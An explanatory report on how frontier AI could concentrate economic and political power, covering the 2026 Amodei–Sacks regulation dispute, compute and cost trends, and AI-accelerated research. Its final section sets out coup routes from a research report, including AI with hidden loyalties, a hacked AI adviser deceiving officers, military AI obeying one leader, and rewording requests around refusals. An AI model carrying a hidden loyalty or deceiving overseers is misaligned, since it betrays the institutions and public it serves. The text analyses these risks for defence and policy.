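# Concentration of Power through AI: Government Oversight or Minimal Regulation of Frontier AI

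## What the dispute is about

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and the dispute is about how to stop those systems from giving a few companies, officials or states power over everyone else. One side wants governments to supervise the companies. The other side expects supervision to leave control of AI to the state and the few firms that can afford to comply, so it prefers to rely on competition and ordinary law.

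A public exchange in August 2026 set the two positions against each other. Gavin Baker, who manages the investment firm Atreides Management, appeared on the *All-In* podcast, which the former White House AI adviser David Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker took the remark as a sign that Anthropic wanted only itself and the US government to decide who could use very powerful AI. Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense". The story is hearsay, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reports that Baker soon thanked an Anthropic employee for correcting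 the record. He said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley had found the story believable.

According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, Baker then argued more generally that if AI is dangerous, there are only two ways to respond. Society can judge it too dangerous to spread and leave it with a few companies and politicians, or judge it too dangerous to concentrate and spread it as widely as possible. Baker preferred to spread it. Sacks agreed, writing that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

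In a reply on X on Saturday 15 August, Amodei called Baker's pair of options "a false choice", because fair institutions can themselves decentralise power. He drew an analogy with the court system, which he said can feel stuffy and elitist but still protects vulnerable people far better than mob justice. He also argued that AI tends to concentrate power whether or not anyone regulates it. He attributed this to the scaling laws, the observed relationship between a model's performance and the resources used to build it (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He favours rules that would slow the leading companies and exempt smaller ones.

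Sacks responded in posts. He said Amodei was proposing "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China, which had no such requirement, moved ahead. He also repeated an older charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, steers regulation to its own advantage.

Everyone in this exchange has a commercial interest in its outcome. Anthropic sells access to its models, and Baker and Sacks are technology investors. That is a reason to examine the mechanisms each side describes and to give little weight to either side's account of the other's motives.

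### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that is frontier AI one year may no longer be the next, because newer models surpass it. In this report, an *AI company* is a firm that develops frontier AI.

*Compute* is the hardware that developers use to train and run AI models, and the operations that hardware performs. Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists growth in compute among the drivers of recent progress, along with better algorithms and larger, higher-quality datasets. Models also use compute after training, each time they produce an answer. A firm with a hundred times as many chips as another can run roughly a hundred times as many copies of the same model.

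Training produces *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. These can be copied like any other data. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

Many AI companies therefore keep their weights on machines they control and sell access over the internet. This lets them monitor what customers do, refuse some requests and close accounts. A government with authority over a company can also control its customers' access. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Kahn notes that this helped prompt a British review of how losing access to American models would harm the country.

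An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can get around its built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning (further training). Being able to modify a model also lets a hospital or a small firm adapt it to its own needs. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by a British government institute that in August 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Many people in the debate call open-weight models "open source", though strictly that term would also cover the code and data used to produce the weights, which developers often do not release.

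Amodei said that open release only shifts power towards the owners of the most compute, because people who download a model's weights still need chips to run them. This is one of the points on which the two sides disagree most directly.

### Market share, influence and unchecked control

People use "concentration of power" for several conditions that differ greatly in how bad they are and how easy they are to undo. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Everyone has some degree of power in this sense. But *concentration of power* here means that a small group can impose its will and others can no longer check or remove it.

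A large market share falls short of that. In May 2026 Sacks compared Anthropic's growth to that of Standard Oil, the American oil trust, and said that a company with 80 per cent of its market is in effect a monopoly, according to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026). A monopolist can overcharge its customers and deprive its rivals of business. But the state can still overrule it, as the US Supreme Court did when it ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911. AI companies are also still small compared with the world economy. The researcher Rose Hadshar observes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Anthropic's revenue, which Kahn puts at an annual rate of $65 billion in August 2026, is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that output.

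A firm can gain influence over government without dominating any market. It can lobby, pay for campaigns, or become a supplier that a ministry cannot easily do without. Others can still challenge this influence as long as rivals can lobby back, journalists can report the arrangement, and voters can replace the officials.

The worst case is an extreme concentration of power, which Stead and Hobbs define by three conditions: AI enables a small group to gain power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Under the last and most important condition, a company that became enormously rich through AI and even abused its position would still fall outside the definition if a court or an election could put things right.

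Hadshar's profile includes an invented story that passes through all of these conditions. A company called Apex AI gets ahead by automating AI research. The US government, afraid of China, then merges American AI development under a single council, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. When the president tries to block a merger that would put 60 per cent of US AI compute in one firm, the council's economic models, which run on Apex systems, forecast collapse, and the attempt fails. By the end, Apex and its partner filter nearly all the information that reaches officials and the public. Nobody stages a coup, and it is hard to say when influence became control. The story is an illustration, not evidence that any of this is likely, but it shows why someone could be relaxed about market share and still worry about where it leads.

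People often present evidence about one of these conditions as evidence about another. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. That figure measures market share and does not establish whether Nvidia could defy a government that set out to restrain it.

### The remedies on offer

Proposals differ mainly in how much authority they give to governments. At one end, *minimal regulation* relies on general law, competition and liability, with few or no rules specific to AI. Sacks set out a version of this on the podcast a week after Amodei's post. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), he argued that companies should coordinate on safety openly, through papers, conferences and published standards, and that liability law already gives them reason to behave responsibly.

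Disclosure duties go a step further by requiring developers to tell the public or an agency how they manage serious risks and what has gone wrong. Developers still need nobody's permission to release a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law that Anthropic supported, mostly imposes duties of this kind. Amodei says it exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

Mandatory testing means that someone other than the developer examines the model. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that a qualified third party should test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The Trump administration was reportedly planning tests of its own in August, but accounts conflicted on whether they would cover open-weight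 models. Amodei understood that they would cover such models as they neared the frontier, while Benzinga cited a report that the White House had told companies open-weight models would be exempt.

Testing a model has limited effect unless someone can act on a bad result, so the next step is a power to block the model. The two camps disagree about what the other is proposing. Amodei supports an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body resembling FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision. Sacks says such a body would in effect be a government agency with the authority to delay releases. The disagreement matters because an official who can forbid a release has much more power than an examiner who publishes findings.

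State ownership would give the government a role inside AI companies. Fortune reported that in June 2026 Sacks called Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to take equity in AI companies a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation. A minority stake might give the public a share of the profits but little say over the models, whereas whoever runs the state would control a nationalised company.

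Finally, international control would require several states to agree on limits and a way to verify compliance. Its supporters doubt that one country can restrain a technology that its rivals continue to develop. A treaty could, for example, cap compute or put the most dangerous work in a joint institution.

People can combine these positions in more ways than the argument on X suggests. Amodei backs disclosure and testing, but he also says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Someone could also want almost no domestic rules but a strict treaty on military AI.

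### Who is arguing

Libertarians object to the state's coercive power and expect regulators to serve the firms they regulate. *Accelerationists* think faster AI development is good and regulation should not slow it. Both groups oppose most AI rules, but an accelerationist has no reason to refuse state help that speeds up development, such as subsidies for data centres. They can also disagree about *preemption*, the displacement of US state laws by federal law. Preemption removes rules that slow developers down by moving authority to Washington, which a libertarian may dislike.

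Advocates of open models care most about who can get the technology. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, agrees that keeping powerful systems from bad actors is critical, but argues that the safety debate has neglected who gets to build and who gets to decide. This camp includes some very large companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories of a July 2026 letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign the letter, which was part of a campaign set off by Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance.

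Safety advocates fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. The advocates disagree about how much to demand. Amodei wants testing and continued development. Anthony Aguirre, head of the safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called in Fortune (2026) for governments to "facilitate a pause on advanced AI development".

Critics of corporate power distrust the companies whatever their release policy. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay promising AI for everyone, Daly objected in *The Future is for Everyone* that giving people a terminal connected to "the king's computer" does not give them a share of the kingdom. In this view, free access to an assistant does not change who owns the technology.

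Oddly, many of the people in this dispute name the same danger. Zuckerberg says in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks others talk about. Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026). Both men run such companies, and although their fears overlap, they draw opposite conclusions about what Washington should do.

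### Holding the capability and checking the holder

The two sides disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Baker and Sacks are mostly concerned with who holds the capability, meaning the weights, the compute to run them at scale, and the people who can put them to use. They want to increase the number of holders. Amodei expects the holders to remain few for technical reasons, and asks who can check them by inspecting what they do, refusing them something they need, or removing them.

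An arrangement can spread power over AI widely without making those who hold it accountable, or the reverse. A single company might hold the best model and still be bound by courts, inspectors and a legislature. If a dozen companies held equally good models and answered to nobody, customers could switch between them, but a bystander harmed by one of them would have little recourse. Any proposal, from minimal regulation to a treaty, therefore needs to be judged on both counts. So does the body that does the checking, because a regulator or government that can stop every AI company has a good deal of power itself.

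Nuclear weapons often come up in this debate because they are the best-known case of governments restricting a technology they thought too dangerous to spread. Kahn points out that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly. The nuclear case is also a warning, because the restrictions left the weapons in the hands of a few states.

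## How the most capable AI comes to be held by a few

Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation because of the compute and money needed to stay at the frontier. Falling prices, better algorithms and imitation work against that tendency. But AI may strengthen it by speeding up AI research at the companies already ahead.

### Returns to scale

Developers begin by training a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell smoothly as compute grew, roughly according to

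L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the compute used in training. With this exponent, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Lowering it by another 11 per cent takes ten times as much again.

Diminishing returns like these do not necessarily favour small developers. The leader pays more and more for each improvement, but a rival that wants to match it must also multiply its spending, and customers will pay extra for the best model. The AI newsletter Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, even though open models have improved, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

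A larger company also has an advantage because a model is trained once and can then be sold to any number of people. Suppose training costs $1 billion. A company with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover the cost, while a company with one million customers needs $1,000. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model.

Training runs may be a smaller obstacle to newcomers than outsiders have assumed. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because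 researchers need it to test their ideas. A newcomer therefore has to pay for many experiments as well as the final training run.

### Chips, cloud and capital

The research group Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $10 billion. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023, equal to about four days of spending at the 2026 rate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, this spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

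Much of the industry's money goes to a few suppliers. Nvidia's share of the AI chip market was 83 per cent by value in early 2026. Its most serious challenger is Google, which gets its own AI chips, called TPUs, through the chip firm Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as two million of Nvidia's H100 chips and twice the previous quarter's total. This growth weakens Nvidia's position but strengthens Google, which also develops frontier AI.

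Nvidia and Google both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their chips. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at about 70 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. This figure includes older and simpler chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is higher. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, from ASML, a Dutch company and the only one that makes them.

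A developer without its own data centres can rent compute from a cloud provider. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Those shares include ordinary business computing, so they are a rough guide to who controls AI compute. All three also develop their own models and have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, so a new AI company may have to rent from a competitor.

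Investment is also lopsided between countries. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in the United States at $109 billion in 2024, about twelve times China's. China's difficulty in getting advanced chips adds to the gap. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison leaves out the rest of each country's capacity.

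Successful AI companies can spend their revenue on more compute, which helps them produce their next model. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The cycle can stall, though. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely moved from about $50 billion in the two months to the end of November 2026.

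Few companies have kept up with these costs. In a review of 2025, Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models, while open models had many more providers.

A company's lead can also be larger than its products suggest, because its own researchers can use each model before customers do. The company may hold a model back to test it, to avoid the expense of serving it widely, or to keep rivals from learning from it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that staff at Anthropic informally report being about twelve times as productive with internal models. Self-reports are weak evidence of how much the models help, but these do show that Anthropic's staff work with models that outsiders cannot use.

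### Falling prices and better algorithms

Once an AI model has reached a given level of capability, that capability quickly gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

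The price falls fastest at the start, by 66 per cent a quarter, and the decline slows to 32 per cent a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, the leading company has to keep producing new capabilities to keep charging a premium.

The 13-fold figure applies to a fixed level of performance, while users tend to move on to harder tasks and more capable models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10 per cent a year. After adjusting for the better quality of newer models, the fall was about 52 per cent. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased the amount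 of text used per task faster than the price of text fell. Roodman and Bye also measured benchmark questions, which may be a poor guide to the cost of long projects. And a price can fall because investors are covering a company's losses.

Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 36 units of compute today would take six next year and one the year after. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates, including a 2025 guess by Amodei, that range from just under threefold to fourfold a year.

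Outsiders can make such estimates only from models they can test and whose training compute they can guess, so the estimates miss methods that a company has used only in unreleased models. If Kaplan is right that people have overestimated the compute behind recent models, they may also have credited compute with gains that came from better algorithms.

A yearly average also doesn't show who has the better algorithms. Rivals can catch up more easily if researchers publish a method or take it to a new employer, while keeping it secret widens the company's lead. A company with more compute can also apply the same improvement on a larger scale. AI companies guard these methods. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, Anthropic removed information from the published report that it said "could accelerate other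 AI developers".

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download and test open-weight models, so tracking them is one way to measure how fast capability spreads. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model followed.

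Estimates of the lag vary with the skill tested. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in cybersecurity at about twice Raschka's general figure. The earlier estimate of four to seven months, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covered slightly older open models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a closed model from December 2025, but comparable in cyber capabilities to one from February 2026. On those tests the open model lagged less in cybersecurity than overall, the reverse of what Barry's and Raschka's figures suggest, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one estimate.

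Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The difference may arise because developers tune their models to public tests, or because the questions leak into the training data.

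All these studies compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company finished a model two months before releasing it, an open-weight model that appeared three months behind would be five months behind. Nobody outside the companies can reliably correct for this, because the correction depends on when the company finished each model and how good it was at the time.

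The same lag in time can also correspond to different gaps in ability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed frontier models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. If frontier models began to improve twice as fast, a four-month lag would correspond to 16 points.

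### How AI research by AI could widen a lead

AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse results at the companies that build them. This could create a feedback loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into stages: a more capable model does more research work, this adds to the total research effort, and the greater effort produces a still more capable model. The company with the best model would enter the loop first, and could keep that model to itself while using it to build the next one.

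Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its rival, and both are moving at the ordinary pace. When the leader reaches a certain capability, it triples its pace. The rival reaches the same point three months later, by which time the leader has made nine more months of ordinary progress. The gap stays at that size if the rival then triples its pace too, and keeps growing if the rival never speeds up. The table shows progress from the point where the leader speeds up, in months at the ordinary pace.

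| Calendar months | Leader | Rival that also speeds up | Gap | Rival that never speeds up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 15 |

After six months, the rival that speeds up is where the leader was after three. It is still three calendar months behind, although the difference in ability has tripled, so measuring only the lag in time would show no change. The rival that never speeds up is fifteen months of ordinary progress behind after six months, but only five calendar months behind, because the leader reached that rival's current position after one month.

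The example assumes that the leader can keep up the faster pace and that the rival learns nothing from the leader. But the rival might hire the leader's staff or train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation). The leader could also run out of easy improvements first. If the leader withheld its best model, though, it would make distillation harder and keep the research benefit to itself.

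### The conflicting evidence of late 2026

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

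Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts could be true if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI is doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. But Kavukcuoglu's remark deserves less weight, because he was talking about his own company's products and the October report included measurements.

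METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

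Doubling overall progress would imply a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, notes that capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress also depends on compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally to it, tripling its rate through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty at each step and for ideas getting harder to find, and roughly estimates a tenfold boost to researchers.

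Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive. In the model Tadepalli uses, the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

To raise that rate 2.5-fold with labour alone, a company would need about 5.3 times as much labour. If it also tripled its research compute, it would need only 2.2 times as much. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration was below half. This is a strong objection to the 80 per cent figure, but it is less reassuring about concentration, because it means a company can also raise the rate by buying more chips.

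Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

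In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The data do not show why the decline sped up. A mundane explanation, offered by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the jump would be catching up, and the pace should slow again.

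Pretraining loss also does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from the results of its attempts at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. A company can therefore take the lead without any change in its pretraining loss, and a sevenfold change in the loss trend does not mean that its models are becoming useful seven times as fast.

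Reinforcement learning may even explain the acceleration at Anthropic. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, through the same technique. OpenAI dominated the frontier for a while, but Anthropic sped up about a year after it and then overtook it. If the next acceleration comes mainly from AI research by AI, a rival might again catch up after a delay. But Davidson thinks the 2026 evidence makes a self-sustaining acceleration moderately more likely, though shortages of compute could still plausibly slow it.

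## How control of advanced AI could become political power

The fear that AI will concentrate political power rests largely on the idea that a ruler with sufficiently capable AI would no longer need people to carry out orders. Today, a company with the best AI model still cannot tax or imprison anyone, and a president who has it still depends on people who can refuse orders. Political power could become concentrated suddenly, through a coup, or over many years, as workers and taxpayers lose their bargaining power.

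### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to run their security forces. A government therefore has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and police, or doing too much harm to the people they come from. Otherwise these forces may overthrow it, or stand aside while someone else does. Soldiers and officials can also disobey a particular order without rebelling against the government.

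A coup takes fewer people than governing does. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, reports that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

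Whether people resist those in power depends heavily on whether they expect others to do the same. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reviews research on protest, which is dangerous for the first few people to join and safer once many have. Under repression, people hide their opinions, so nobody knows how many others would join. A soldier deciding whether to refuse an order faces much the same problem.

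### Secrecy and the number of people involved

Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The probability that all 100 keep it secret is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the probability rises to 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent.

The 5 per cent is an invented figure, and people may be much better at keeping secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated rates of exposure from three real scandals. In this model, the probability that a conspiracy of N people comes to light within t years is

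L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

where p is each person's chance of exposing it in a year. The highest of the three estimates of p, from a scandal over the FBI's forensic work, is 0.000245. At that rate, 100 people would have about a 98 per cent chance of keeping a secret for a year. But Grimes chose assumptions that favour the conspirators, such as counting all 30,000 employees of the US National Security Agency as party to its internet surveillance, so these are minimum rates. An order to overthrow the government would probably also alarm more people than a bad laboratory practice that had gone on for years.

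Both calculations treat people as independent, which they aren't. A plotter picks people who seem loyal, and those people watch each other and fear the same punishment. Suppose it is equally likely that all 100 people would never talk and that each has a 10 per cent chance of talking. The average chance is still 5 per cent, but the order now stays secret about half the time. Dependence can also work against the plotter, because one open refusal may show others that they are not alone. People also weigh what they stand to gain or lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the work of the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving it. Legal protection for whistleblowers reduces what they would lose.

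Copies of one AI model are far more likely than people to act alike, because they have the same weights. If the model had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the order and 100 copies always responded identically, the chance that any of them exposed it would still be only 5 per cent. The same property could make AI a better safeguard than an army of people. If the model reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse without needing to know whether the others would.

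Copies of an AI model can respond differently to the same request because of chance or because they have different information. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the request or split it into parts that look harmless. A soldier who refuses an order remembers it and can tell a journalist, but an order that a model refuses may leave no record unless someone has set up a log.

### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

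An *AI-enabled coup* is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group using advanced AI. Forethought's report considers AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. It identifies three developments that would make such a coup easier.

In the first, institutions replace their staff with AI that puts one leader's instructions above everything else. This could happen even if the leader isn't planning a coup. A president who is commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to want military robots to obey presidential orders. The developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the president without deciding what the robots should do when the two conflict. Even careful developers would find this hard to decide, because in a constitutional crisis the president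 and the courts may disagree about what the law is. In a war, the military might deploy the robots before anyone had resolved the question.

The second development is a hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but secretly advances someone else's interests, as a human spy would. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely source, because they have the most control over how their models are built. If AI took over most of the development work, fewer employees would be able to notice a hidden loyalty. Detection methods will also improve, but outside auditors could still miss one if their own AI were much weaker than the company's, or if the company gave them too little access.

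The third is exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A company can get far ahead of its rivals, and access can also narrow within the company. Employees now need the newest models for their research, but if AI did that research, a few executives or officials could keep the best models to themselves and cite security as the reason.

These developments also reinforce each other. An executive whose AI workforce obeys without question could use it to build a hidden loyalty into later models. Exclusive access to the best models would make that loyalty harder for others to discover.

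### Five routes to a coup

The report describes four ways to seize power using military AI, as well as traditional coups, and proposes a safeguard against each.

| Route | What the plotter would need | Main safeguard proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering military AI to act | Military AI that obeys one leader even against the law | Divide command, so that nobody alone controls enough systems for a coup |
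| Using a hidden loyalty | Military AI that secretly serves someone outside the chain of command | Audit the models and buy from several independent developers |
| Hacking military AI | A large lead in hacking, and military systems with weaknesses in common | Use the best AI to secure critical systems first |
| Building a force in secret | A large lead in weapons research, and factories that run without people | Have several government bodies oversee weapons development |
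| Staging a conventional coup or dismantling checks on power | Better strategy, propaganda and surveillance than any opponent has | Share AI for planning and analysis widely, and bar partisan use of government AI |

A head of state could use robots to seize power without having a technical lead over anyone, because he or she could buy them on the open market from companies that compete fiercely. Building a force in secret would be the most demanding route, since the plotter would need new weapons, factories and robots before the government noticed.

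A conventional coup does not require military AI. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few conspirators hack it so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support, and the officers who might have resisted do not act. The conspirators change what each officer expects the others to do, without replacing anyone.

A head of state could also dismantle checks on power gradually and legally. Many governments have powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. A leader could use cheap AI labour to investigate every opponent for minor offences and to replace officials who might have refused to take part or gone to the press.

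### What developers could do

Forethought wants AI companies to start with written rules. One such document is the *model specification*, which describes how a developer wants its model to behave and which the model is trained to follow. Under Forethought's proposal, the specification would require the model to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty or get around the company's security. Contracts with governments would contain similar restrictions, because a government cannot change a contract on its own.

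Some developers have begun to write such rules. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) cites statements from 2026 in which Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation.

Rules have little effect if the people at the top can switch them off, so much of the report deals with restraining a company's own executives. It recommends that developers:

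- log how staff use powerful models, and check the logs against each person's duties;
- require several people to approve access to any version without the usual restrictions;
- divide the development of each model between teams, and have more than one person review the code;
- give independent auditors access to the model's internal workings and training data;
- record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, so that others can check that nobody has altered them;
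- have a team try to defeat all of these measures, as a plotter would.

Companies should also tell outsiders what their unreleased models can do and how much compute each project uses. The report recommends making most capabilities public, but not those for developing weapons, which places it between the two sides of the public dispute over access. Several independent bodies should supervise the weapons capabilities, because the risk of a coup would be greatest if one actor controlled them.

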